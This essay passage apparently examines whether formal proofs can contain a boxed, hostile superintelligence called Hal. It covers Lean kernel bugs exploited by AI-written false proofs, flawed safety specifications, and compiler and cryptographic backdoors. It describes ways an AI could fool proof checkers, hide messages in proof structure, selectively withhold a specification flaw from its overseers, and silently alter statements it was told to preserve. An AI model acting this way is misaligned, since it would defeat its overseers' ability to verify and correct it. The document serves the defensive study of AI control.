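Comparator's optional second kernel, nanoda, should have rejected the disproof, but a recent version accepted it too. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained why in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Nanoda did check the part of the disproof that Lean's kernel skipped, but it wrongly accepted what it found there because of a bug of its own, unrelated to Lean's.

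Nanoda's bug was already public, and a fix had come out about a week before Lean's bug was reported. Kumar believed this was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI had read about nanoda's bug. Either way, two kernels wrongly accepted the same file, each because of a different bug.

Kumar wasn't a neutral tester, since he helped create a rival checker and published the disproof as his company was launching a product based on that checker. People who examined the disproof closely could also tell that it was a cheat. But most mathematicians expect the Collatz conjecture to be true, so they were bound to examine a disproof closely. Keepers who ask for a proof that a successor is safe will hope to get one, and they will have no similar reason to doubt it.

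The August release notes from Lean (2026) list several more bugs, including a second one that could get past Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. In September Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more, which he had found using the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then wrote two working exploits for one of them, and nanoda caught both. But nanoda accepted the false proof that came from another, because it had the same gap as Lean's kernel, although different people had written the two kernels in different languages.

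The third September bug was in Lean's memory management, not its logic. Lean counts how many parts of a program are using each piece of data, and on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a proof could push such a count past its maximum. This corrupted the kernel's memory, which an attacker could use to prove a contradiction. According to the September release notes (Lean, 2026), Lean also now rejects old versions of the library it uses for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in them could produce unsound results.

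By mid-September the developers had fixed eight definite soundness bugs in about two months, counting the one in memory management and another outside the kernel.

A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, also reported in September, was less serious. Anthropic had announced a complete Lean proof of the theorem that ran to 13 million lines. The security firm Trail of Bits then produced a false proof that fit in a single screenshot. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how it worked. A routine for handling text gave one result by its logical definition and another when run as compiled code, and the two results together made a contradiction.

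Lean's editor showed blue ticks beside this proof, but the kernel wasn't at fault. The proof relied on the result of compiled code, and Lean recorded this reliance as an extra axiom. Anyone who printed the list of axioms would have seen it, and Comparator's fifth step would have rejected the proof.

These cases are evidence of what AI models can do when people ask them to look for bugs, but they are little evidence of whether a model would cheat unprompted. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without explicit instructions. That is reassuring about present models, but it doesn't help Hal's keepers much, since they have decided to treat Hal as hostile.

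### Adding more checkers

People usually guard against a bug in one checker by running several. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and "a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another" (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

Using several checkers works very well against honest mistakes. Suppose a mistaken proof has a one in a thousand chance of getting past any given checker, and the checkers' errors are independent. Two checkers will both miss the mistake one time in a million, and three will all miss it one time in a billion.

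Hal can search for the rare exception, so a checker can fail against Hal if it has even one bug that Hal can find and use. If each of the three checkers has an independent 50% chance of having such a bug, the chance that all three do is 12.5%. The bugs don't have to be the same, as the Collatz case showed, but Hal has to exploit them all in a single proof, which may sometimes be impossible.

More checkers would still help if their bugs were independent. Breitner reports that the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers, now has 36. If each had a 50% chance of having a usable bug, independently of the others, the chance that all 36 did would be about one in 69 billion.

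But the checkers aren't independent. Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug too, because its author copied the official kernel's method for that kind of definition. Lean's logic also has no complete written specification apart from the kernel itself, so anyone who writes a new checker has to study the kernel and may reproduce its mistakes. Even checkers that share no code can have the same bug if their authors overlook the same possibility, which may explain the September bug in both Lean's kernel and nanoda. Nobody knows how many independent checkers the 36 are equivalent to.

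In his postmortem, De Moura still defends checking proofs with a second kernel. The false disproof needed two distinct bugs in two kernels, and it failed against the current version of nanoda. He concludes that the practice works as long as people keep both kernels up to date.

Hal's keepers could go further by writing a checker that Hal has never seen. Hal could study the published checkers for bugs, as AI models did in 2026, but it would have to guess at the bugs in a secret one. If the keepers could wait to run the successor, it would also be worth storing the proof and checking it again every few months, as people find and fix more bugs in the checkers.

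### Smaller checkers

A shorter checker has fewer places for bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responds to the Collatz case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* by asking why Lean's kernel has so much in it. People have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and he admits that another could turn up tomorrow.

The kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant with a much simpler logic than Lean's, is about 500 lines long. Lean's kernel is much larger, partly because it has built-in rules for complicated definitions and can carry out calculations itself. HOL Light builds such definitions out of simpler steps, all of which the kernel checks. The Collatz bug was in Lean's built-in rules for definitions, so a kernel like HOL Light's wouldn't have contained the faulty code.

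The disadvantage of a simpler kernel is that proofs become longer and slower to check. A kernel that can multiply needs one step to confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. One that has only the most basic rules of logic has to multiply digit by digit and justify each step. The extra steps make little difference for one multiplication, but they could matter a great deal for a proof about a superintelligence.

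A short checker also depends on a lot of other software. People would have to read only Tegmark and Omohundro's few hundred lines, but if those lines are in Python, they need an interpreter with hundreds of thousands more, and an operating system below that. Lean's memory bug shows that an attacker can reach the proof-checking kernel through this kind of supporting software. Tampering with the compiler could have the same effect.

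### Checkers with proofs of their own

Breitner thinks the real fix is a checker that has been proved correct. Lean4Lean is a long-running attempt at this. Mario Carneiro wrote it in Lean so that he and others could use Lean to prove things about it. When the Collatz bug appeared, the proofs didn't yet fully cover the part of the checker that contained it.

Candle, the checker that Kumar helped to create, is a version of HOL Light that has been proved sound. It is part of the CakeML project, whose compiler has also been proved correct, so the guarantee covers the machine code as well as the source code. Speed is still a problem. According to CakeML's release notes, recent improvements to the kernel cut the running time of one of Candle's test scripts from 57 minutes to 30.

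Breitner wrote a verified checker for Lean, called con-leche, while on leave in the second half of 2026. It soon had an important test when Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis was still an open problem when Christiano wrote about it. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude model.

The proof is about 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take 197 days, so in practice everyone has to rely on checkers. A day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in it. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem was the one experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Lean's own kernel, the verified checkers con-leche and con-ron, and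 several other checkers had accepted the proof.

On the day of the announcement, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a table of results showing that nanoda accepted the entire proof in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). However, he ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool whose AI comes from the same company as the AI used for the proof. The keepers of an AI like Hal couldn't rely on such a table. In this case, though, dozens of other people had built the proof on their own computers and obtained the same exported file.

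The two verified checkers come with a proof that they can't accept a false theorem. This proof is "relative to set theory", according to the communities' statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026). It assumes that the usual axioms for sets, on which most of mathematics rests, are sound. Any proof that Lean's logic is sound has to assume something that Lean's logic can't establish, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

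That is a very mild assumption compared with trusting the code of an ordinary kernel. Mathematicians have worked with these axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction. A superintelligence might find one, but that contradiction would overturn much of mathematics as well as con-leche.

The keepers also have to trust the program that checked the proof that con-leche is sound. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on the limits of AI safety, raised this problem in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). Every verifier needs another verifier to check it, and the second needs a third. The chain either goes on forever or stops at something people accept without verification. He concludes that further checking can make people more confident in a result, but never certain of it.

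Yampolskiy is right that we can't be certain, but the regress is a smaller problem for the box than it sounds. Hal writes only the proof about its successor. People wrote con-leche and the proof of its soundness before Hal existed, and they weren't trying to deceive anyone. A bug in the program that checked their work could have let a flawed proof through only if they hit it by accident, and independent checks are good at catching that kind of error. This defence is weaker if an AI wrote the verified checker or its proof, because that AI could have left a gap for Hal to use.

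### A bet on the next exploit

Two specialists have made a public bet about whether an AI-written Lean proof will fool experts. One is a researcher in formal methods, the field that uses proofs to establish properties of software, and the other writes Lean code that changes how Lean itself behaves. The researcher wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and it takes 48 hours or more for anyone to discover that it is flawed. The flaw can be an exploited bug or a subtly wrong statement. The loser will give $256 to a charity of the winner's choice.

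Both expect more soundness bugs. The researcher's main argument is that AI companies increasingly train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, so an exploit earns the same reward as a real proof. This sort of training has often taught models to cheat. A model trained until it could get past both Lean and the company's own monitoring might also have become good at deceiving people.

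The Lean programmer accepts most of this but thinks an exploit would be hard to hide. The exported proof is only data, so experts can safely examine it in as many ways as they like. An exploit that gets past the kernel will probably look odd when examined another way. For example, when someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

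This is a good argument about the AI models of the next year, but it is less convincing about a superintelligence, which could run the same tests on its own proof and revise it until nothing looked odd. The programmer also makes an exception for very long proofs. People can audit a short proof by hand, but a small exploit inside an enormous one is "a completely different story". A proof that Hal's successor is safe could easily be longer than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

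## Whether the proved statement is the right one

A perfect proof checker would show Hal's keepers that the successor satisfies their specification, but not that their specification is the right one. If the specification mistakenly allows an unsafe successor, Hal could give them a valid proof that such a successor meets it. Hal wouldn't need a soundness bug in the checker, because the checker would be right to accept the proof.

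### Specifying a sorting program

A program that sorts numbers should turn the list 3, 1, 3, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 3. A programmer might write the specification as "the output is in order", meaning that no number is larger than the one after it. But a program that always returns an empty list also satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order.

The programmer could add that the same numbers must appear in the output as in the input. This rules out the empty list but still allows 1, 2, 3, because each of those numbers appears in both lists and the specification doesn't limit how often. If the numbers were payments, one person would not be paid.

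A second repair requires each number to appear as many times in the output as in the input. Now only 1, 2, 3, 3 passes, and every other list of numbers also has exactly one correct output.

The specification still covers only the output. A program that meets it could sort by trying every possible order until it found the right one. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so at a billion per second this could take 77 years. The program could also send a copy of the list to a stranger before returning the right answer. If it sorts employees by salary, it can put two employees with the same salary in either order. A hostile author could hide a message in those choices, as Hal could in the order of a proof's steps.

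The programmer can add a time limit, a ban on network use, and a rule for ordering ties to the specification. These additions are easy once someone has thought of them, but no proof can show that the programmer has thought of everything. Such a proof would need a formal statement of what the programmer wants, which is what the specification was supposed to be.

### Specifying a safe successor

Hal's keepers might start with the statement "The successor never kills anyone." A successor that does nothing would satisfy it, and would be useless but harmless. A successor that builds a second machine might also satisfy it, even if that machine kills people.

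The keepers could instead require that the successor never make anyone more likely to die than if it did nothing. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, gives a similar example, a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing.

This version counts the deaths that the second machine causes. But suppose people come to depend on the successor for food and electricity. If it stopped working, everyone might have a 10% chance of dying. The successor could then kill one person in ten at random and still meet the condition.

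As a second repair, the keepers could compare the successor's world with one in which nobody switched it on. That would allow the successor to keep everyone sedated, with excellent medical care. People would have no accidents and commit no murders, so they might well live longer than they would without the successor. A ban on sedating people without their consent would prevent this, unless the successor could persuade them to agree.

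With the sorting program, two repairs left only one acceptable list. The keepers have no similar stopping point, because they don't have a single correct successor in mind. Their repairs also add words like "death" and "consent". Someone has to define these formally before anyone can prove anything about them, and Hal can look for a weakness in each definition.

Proving that the successor has good motives wouldn't be enough either. Hal could design a successor that sincerely tries to help people but is bad at recognising one particular danger, such as another AI like Hal. The proof of its good intentions would be correct, but people would still be relying on an AI with a weakness that Hal chose.

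### How specifications go wrong

Mathematicians have kept unusually good records of such mistakes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean and maintained by Google DeepMind with outside contributors. About 1,600 are open conjectures, so nobody could test them by writing out a known proof. Contributors have found and fixed 291 statements that didn't mean what was intended. In 252 of these cases, the original text was clear but someone mistranslated it into Lean.

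Many of these mistakes were omissions, like the one in the first sorting specification. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a calculus theorem, which says that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum on that set. If the translator forgets to say that the set isn't empty, the theorem becomes false, because an empty set has no point where the function could reach a maximum. Lean still accepts this version as well-formed, since it checks only that the statement makes grammatical sense.

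A definition can also mean something other than what its reader expects. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. Suppose the keepers measure harm and benefit in natural numbers and require that "benefit minus harm is at least zero". Every successor would pass, even one that does a million units of harm and no good, because subtraction in this arithmetic never gives a result below zero.

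Even the order of the words can change the meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* includes a version of the calculus theorem with two phrases swapped. In the original, one point is at least as high as every other. The swapped version requires only that for every point there is one at least as high, which is always true because each point is as high as itself. A safety condition could go wrong in the same way. "There is a button that stops the successor in every emergency" is a useful guarantee. "In every emergency there is a button that stops the successor" is much weaker, because the button could be different each time and there might be nobody who knows which one it is.

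A more deceptive mistake is an assumption that nothing satisfies. One contributor to *Formal Conjectures* wanted to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + x + 5. But in Lean, every polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, with zeros for all the higher powers of x. Zero is even, so no polynomial fitted the definition. Anyone could then have proved any claim about all such polynomials, since there were no counterexamples.

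The keepers might require a successor to obey its operators whenever they fully understand its plans. If no operator ever fully understands a superintelligence's plans, a successor that never obeys would satisfy this requirement.

Finally, a proved statement can be true of the world model but false of the world if the model omits a physical effect. A proof that a program sends nothing over the network could be correct even if the computer's radiation carries a signal, because the model doesn't include radiation. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the contents of the next row. A proof doesn't cover this if it assumes that memory changes only when the program writes to it.

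### A verified program with two bugs

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened in April 2026 when a programmer had an AI agent attack lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten other AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing less than a gigabyte of data and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged, so by itself it doesn't show that lean-zip makes files smaller.

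The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that the attacking agent wouldn't give up after reading that the code had "no bugs". Over a weekend, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times on distorted files. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is a very good result for software of this kind, but it did find two bugs.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads the header of a ZIP archive. The header of a 156-byte file could state that the file contained several exabytes of data, each a billion gigabytes. Lean-zip tried to set aside that much memory without checking the figure, and crashed. Ordinary unzip programs compare the stated size with the size of the file. Nobody had proved any theorems about this part of the program, so the crash didn't contradict anything the agents had proved.

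The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run. The proofs had assumed that the runtime worked. To store n bytes of data, it set aside n + 24 bytes. If n was 2^64 − 1, the largest number the runtime could handle, the sum wrapped around to 23, as a car's odometer returns to zero after its last number. The runtime then set aside only 23 bytes, and the program could write far more data than that and overwrite other parts of its memory.

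So the proofs worked wherever they applied. Earlier researchers likewise found bugs in the unverified front end of CompCert, a C compiler, but none in its verified optimisation steps. This is encouraging for ordinary software, but less so for the box, because Hal could put harmful behaviour in whatever the specification doesn't cover.

### When an AI proves an easier statement

AI systems have already proved statements that were easier than the ones people cared about, without anyone intending to cheat. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved within hours a question that had been open for almost 30 years. It was problem 124 on a website that collects questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

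Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, explained in the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn 2025) that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which Erdős published in two obscure collections in 1997. The harder version, from a 1996 paper with three co-authors, was still open. Bloom guessed that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 too and written it down wrongly. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes a similar account from the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis and that without it the problem followed from a known result.

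The Lean statement also contained an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Even a correct translation would have matched only Erdős's wording, which probably wasn't what he meant. Apparently nobody noticed the mismatch for almost three decades, until Aristotle proved the statement too easily.

A larger trial had similar results. Researchers ran a Google DeepMind system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it settled nine of them. Adamczewski and Bloom (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026) point out that these nine statements came from seven problems, and that the system unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. One of the others asks about the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which mathematicians can define in several ways. The system disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

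Hal's keepers would face the same difficulty defining a word like "harm", and Hal would have strong reason to prefer the definition that suits it.

In February 2026 Tao warned about such problems as mathematicians were preparing to judge AI solutions to ten challenge problems. He thought a Lean proof could give extremely high confidence if people used Lean correctly. But he said if an AI wrote the proof without an expert's supervision, it could be "unsatisfactory or even worthless". The proof might add axioms or use malicious code, which Comparator is designed to catch. Or the statement might contain a subtle error that lets the AI prove it on a technicality. Tao considered this a particular risk when an AI had also written the statement.

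Comparator can't check whether the statement is the right one. Its developer, Henrik Böving, said in the discussion *FRO's new verifier* (Rute 2025) that the challenge file, which contains the statement, has to be trustworthy "under all circumstances". He warned that it is easy to fall into the trap of generating this file automatically from an untrusted source such as an AI. Jason Rute, who started the discussion, expected many challenge files to contain mistakes anyway.

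### How often translations go wrong

Google DeepMind's collection gives a rough idea of how often statements are still wrong after experts have reviewed them. People rechecked 100 of its statements and found that at least 14 didn't match the intended mathematics. Seven of these were slightly different but no easier, and four were impossible to prove. The remaining three were weaker than intended, so a prover could get credit for a result it hadn't proved. Only this last group is dangerous for the keepers, because the others would at worst lead them to reject a good design.

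Machine-written statements are harder to judge because there are so many of them. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses an automatic test for problems that have a single correct answer. If a prover can prove the formal statement both with 12 as the answer and with 15, the statement must be wrong, perhaps because it contains an assumption that nothing satisfies.

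The test flagged 1.8% of the problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol translated. In a wider test of several translation models, the provers could prove 46% of the statements with at least one answer. They flagged 5.4% of all the statements, or about 12% of those they could prove. The researchers deliberately gave the translators a wrong answer half the time, which may have raised this rate. But the test catches only statements that the provers can prove twice, so it misses many other errors. The share of bad statements was highest for the hardest set of problems.

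AI translators can also correct mistakes without telling anyone. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean rejected the step as written, so the system revised it until Lean accepted it, even though the developers had instructed it to preserve the student's meaning when the student was wrong.

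The keepers would want to know about their own mistakes, such as an incoherent safety condition. If a translator makes the condition coherent without telling them, they will see only that Lean accepts it, and the translator will have decided what the condition means.

All these figures come from mathematics, where terms usually have settled definitions. *OEIS Open* (2026) notes that the risk of mistranslation is relatively low for conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, because they need only elementary operations. The risk is higher when a statement depends on long chains of definitions. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, stress that a formal statement also gets its meaning from the surrounding material and from unwritten conventions. A specification for a successor would need long chains of definitions about people and society,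 and most of the conventions would be unwritten, so the error rate would probably be much higher than for competition problems.

### The model and the world

Even a perfect translation would leave the question of whether the world model is right. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI, which makes the role of the model explicit. It has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
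2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

For example, engineers might want to prove that a delivery drone never comes within ten metres of a person. Their world model could include the drone's motors, winds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, and a camera that detects everyone in view. The proof would then show that the drone keeps its distance if these assumptions hold. It wouldn't cover a stronger gust or a person the camera misses because they're under a large umbrella.

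The framework lets engineers use a range of models instead of one exact model and prove that the drone is safe in all of them, without knowing how likely each one is. A wider range is more likely to include the real world, but it also makes the proof harder. If the range is wide enough, only a drone that never takes off can be proved safe.

Critics say nobody has proved anything this strong about a machine in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal methods to look for design errors in its landing computer. They didn't prove that the rover would land safely, which also depended on the parachute, the terrain and the Martian atmosphere. About half of all Mars missions have failed, mostly for reasons other than software. Manufacturers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but none can prove that its cars won't crash.

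Biology would be much harder. Supporters of the framework have suggested proving that a machine for making DNA will never produce anything dangerous. The most direct version of this would require the world model to predict what a new virus does inside a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has roughly 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, compares such proposals to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

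Defenders of the framework accept many of these points but don't think past practice is a good guide. Formal proofs were rare because experts took so long to write them, and AI is greatly shortening that time. People will also face much more capable attackers, against whom ordinary testing isn't enough.

The defenders are probably right that proofs will take little effort to produce, as lean-zip and the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggest. But easier proofs don't supply missing facts. For example, deduction can't show what an unknown molecule does in the gut unless the answer already follows from something people know.

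Engineers can sometimes avoid needing the missing facts by proving something narrower, such as that the DNA machine makes only sequences on an approved list. The proof would then be about the machine's software and locks, which they can model well, and biologists would be responsible for the list. This is a good way to control a machine with a fixed purpose. It is less useful for a successor, because people want a superintelligence to do things that nobody has thought to list.

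### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple tried to put the framework into practice at ARIA, the British research agency, as the first director of a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA planned to give £18 million of this to a single team to develop the machine learning, according to its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*.

ARIA dropped that plan in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would soon exist anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen none of the applicants. He has since become an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann has taken over as director, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page.

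The original programme also had a political aim, which was to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that requires proofs of safety. In her May 2026 plan, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, has moved the £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and will apply them to cybersecurity first.

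Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a model of a program can be very close to the program itself. An American military research project also set a good precedent by using formally verified software in real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board. The verified parts held up against professional attackers. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems.

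But this is far from proving that a superintelligence is safe in the wider world. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, where models are less exact. She also notes that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people most need to examine.

### Auditing a specification

The simplest audit is to read the specification carefully. This works better for famous conjectures than for anything new. Mathematicians had examined the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before Claude proved it, and OpenAI's recent proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, used a statement already in Google DeepMind's collection. When Adamczewski and Bloom needed 18 new statements for their benchmark, Bloom, who knows these problems as well as anyone, reviewed them all.

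In the discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute 2025), the mathematician Timothy Chow says that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in a paper, even with a cooperative author. Readers also miss mismatches. In the study that looked for two provable answers, two judges reviewed 225 flagged statements and both thought 17 were faithful. Both changed their minds about all 17 after learning that Lean had accepted two answers for each, a hint that Hal's keepers wouldn't get.

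A better method is to prove consequences that should follow from the specification. The programmer with the sorting program might try to prove that the output is always as long as the input. The attempt would fail with either of the first two specifications, and the programmer would see why. Trying to find an example that satisfies all the assumptions also helps, and would have exposed the definition that no polynomial fitted. *Formal Conjectures* relies heavily on such tests, and more than a third of its statements exist only to check or support definitions. But people can test only the consequences they think of, so a programmer who never thought about speed won't test for it.

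Auditors can also look for absurd designs that pass. They might ask a person or an AI to find the worst sorting program that meets the specification, which would immediately turn up a program that always returns an empty list. Google DeepMind regularly has AlphaProof try to prove and disprove the open conjectures in its collection, and most of the successes reveal a mistake in the statement. A surprisingly easy proof, as with Erdős's problem 124, is a good reason to reread the statement.

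This search is useful because one absurd design is enough to show that the specification is bad. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the specification is good, because Hal is a far better searcher and might find one that the searchers missed. For a successor, the auditors must also be able to recognise an absurd design. The empty list is obviously wrong, but a successor's faults might appear only after it has run for years.

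Independent teams can catch some errors that a single team misses. One team might describe sorting as before, in terms of order and the number of times each item appears. Another might say that the first number in the output is the smallest in the input, the second is the next smallest, and so on. A proof checker can confirm that the two descriptions allow exactly the same outputs. If one team had forgotten about repeated numbers, the proof would fail. Rute similarly suggests restating an AI-proved theorem without looking at the AI's version, then using the AI's proof to establish the new statement.

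However, both teams can start from the same mistake. Neither description of sorting mentions speed or the network. In 39 of the 291 corrected statements in *Formal Conjectures*, the fault lay in the original text or in a convention it didn't spell out. Two teams working from the same text might well have agreed on the wrong statement, and two teams formalising Erdős's 1997 question would probably have agreed on the easier version. The teams could also honestly disagree about what a successor should do, and no proof could settle that disagreement.

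People can also keep checking the world model after the successor starts running. Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare what happens with what the model predicts and raise an alarm when they differ. The operators of a power grid could then switch to a simpler backup system. Such monitoring is much less reassuring for a superintelligence, which by then might not let anyone switch it off.

### Asking the boxed AI for help

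AI can already help with all of these audits. Reviewers at *Formal Conjectures* use language models to compare formal statements with their sources, and most new contributors use AI to write the statements. Safeguarded AI's goals include tools that find hidden assumptions and counterexamples for people to examine. Ammann acknowledges that the value of this help still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are.

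The keepers may be tempted to ask Hal to audit the specification, since it is by far the best auditor they have. They can safely use some of its answers, apart from the risks of letting it send longer messages. If Hal offers an absurd design and claims that it meets the specification, they can check the claim. If they write down a consequence they expect the specification to have and Hal proves that it follows, a proof checker can confirm the proof.

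But the keepers can't rely on Hal to find everything. Suppose the specification has 20 faults. Hal could report 19 of them, help with the repairs, and keep quiet about the one it plans to use. The keepers' own auditors would then find far fewer problems than before, and everyone would become more confident in a specification that still had the fault Hal had chosen. Hal could also choose to report the faults whose repairs would be useful to it. In the example of the successor that people depend on for food, the condition about doing nothing was itself a repair.

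The keepers could demand a proof that no faults remain. To check it, they would need a formal definition of "fault" that covers every design they would regret building. That definition would be another specification, at least as hard to write as the first, and Hal could search it for mistakes in the same way.

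## Hidden backdoors in designs

Hal's keepers might give up on writing a complete specification and study the design itself. Hal could hand over a program, a chip, a messaging protocol, or the weights of a neural network (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Experts would read what they could, test the design for as long as they liked, and build it only if they found nothing wrong. People vet most products this way, and it works fairly well when the maker isn't trying to fool them.

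### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the classic example of a maker who is trying to fool them in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture. It concerns compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, and build each new version with the previous one. Thompson's attack works as follows:

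1. The attacker changes the compiler so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. The attacker makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it adds both changes to the result.
3. The attacker builds this corrupt compiler once and then restores the original source code.

All the source code is now clean, but anyone who rebuilds the compiler from it gets another corrupt compiler, because the corrupt one compiles it. Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code can protect people who run code written by someone they don't trust.

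In 2005, David Wheeler published a way to detect Thompson's attack, called diverse double-compiling, and he developed it in his 2009 doctoral thesis. The method checks a suspect compiler, A, using a second compiler, B, from a different source. The tester first uses B to translate A's source code. The resulting compiler should behave as A's source code specifies, although its machine code will differ from A's because B translates code differently. The tester then uses this new compiler to translate A's source code again. If A has no backdoor, the second result should match A bit for bit, but if A contains Thompson's attack, the files will differ because the second result lacks it. Wheeler tried this on several real compilers, including one with a deliberate backdoor, which the comparison exposed.

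The method assumes that B doesn't contain the same trap. B can have bugs, and even backdoors, as long as none of them affects how it translates A's source code. The compilers must also produce the same output every time, since a time stamp would make two files that should match differ. A match shows only that A's machine code corresponds to its source code. Somebody still has to read the source code, and they could miss malicious code written to look innocent, which programmers have held contests to write.

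Hal's keepers are well placed to meet Wheeler's assumption, because they have compilers that people wrote long before Hal existed. They should accept programs from Hal only as source code. This doesn't help much with a neural network, which has no readable source. The nearest equivalent is the training program, the data, and the random numbers that the training started from. To make the comparison, the keepers would have to repeat the whole training.

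### A suspicious random number generator

A published design can also have a backdoor in plain sight. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included a random number generator called Dual_EC in one of its standards, with the support of the National Security Agency (NSA). Encryption software uses such generators to choose secret keys, so anyone who can predict the output can read the messages.

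Dual_EC uses two fixed constants, and the standard didn't explain where they came from. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the constants might know a secret relationship between them.

A toy version of the generator raises the constants 5 and 10 to the power of its secret state and keeps only the remainders after dividing by 23. If the state is 7, the generator outputs 17, the remainder of 5^7, and its next state is 14, the remainder of 10^7. With much larger numbers, an outsider who saw the output couldn't feasibly work out either state. But the person who chose the constants knows that 5^3 leaves a remainder of 10, so they can find the next state by cubing the output, because 17^3 also leaves 14. They can then predict everything the generator produces afterwards.

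The real generator uses points on a curve and drops 16 bits of each output, so an insider would also have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do very quickly.

In 2013 newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC and later withdrew it. Nobody has published the secret relationship between the standard's constants, so the public still doesn't know whether anyone has it. But the weakness was real, as a 2015 case showed. The network equipment company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced one of the Dual_EC constants. Whoever chose the new constant could probably decrypt the firewalls' traffic.

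Outside experts saw the danger in Dual_EC within about a year, which is encouraging, but the design was short and they knew the mathematics well. Even then, they could show only that a backdoor was possible. The usual remedy is to generate constants by a public procedure that leaves the designer no choice over their values. The people overseeing a boxed superintelligence could likewise insist on choosing every arbitrary number in its designs themselves, but they would need to be able to tell which numbers were arbitrary.

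### The limits of testing

Experts can test a design even if they don't understand it. A standard rule of thumb is that if a design passes n random tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 3/n of all inputs. A trillion clean tests would suggest a failure rate below three in a trillion.

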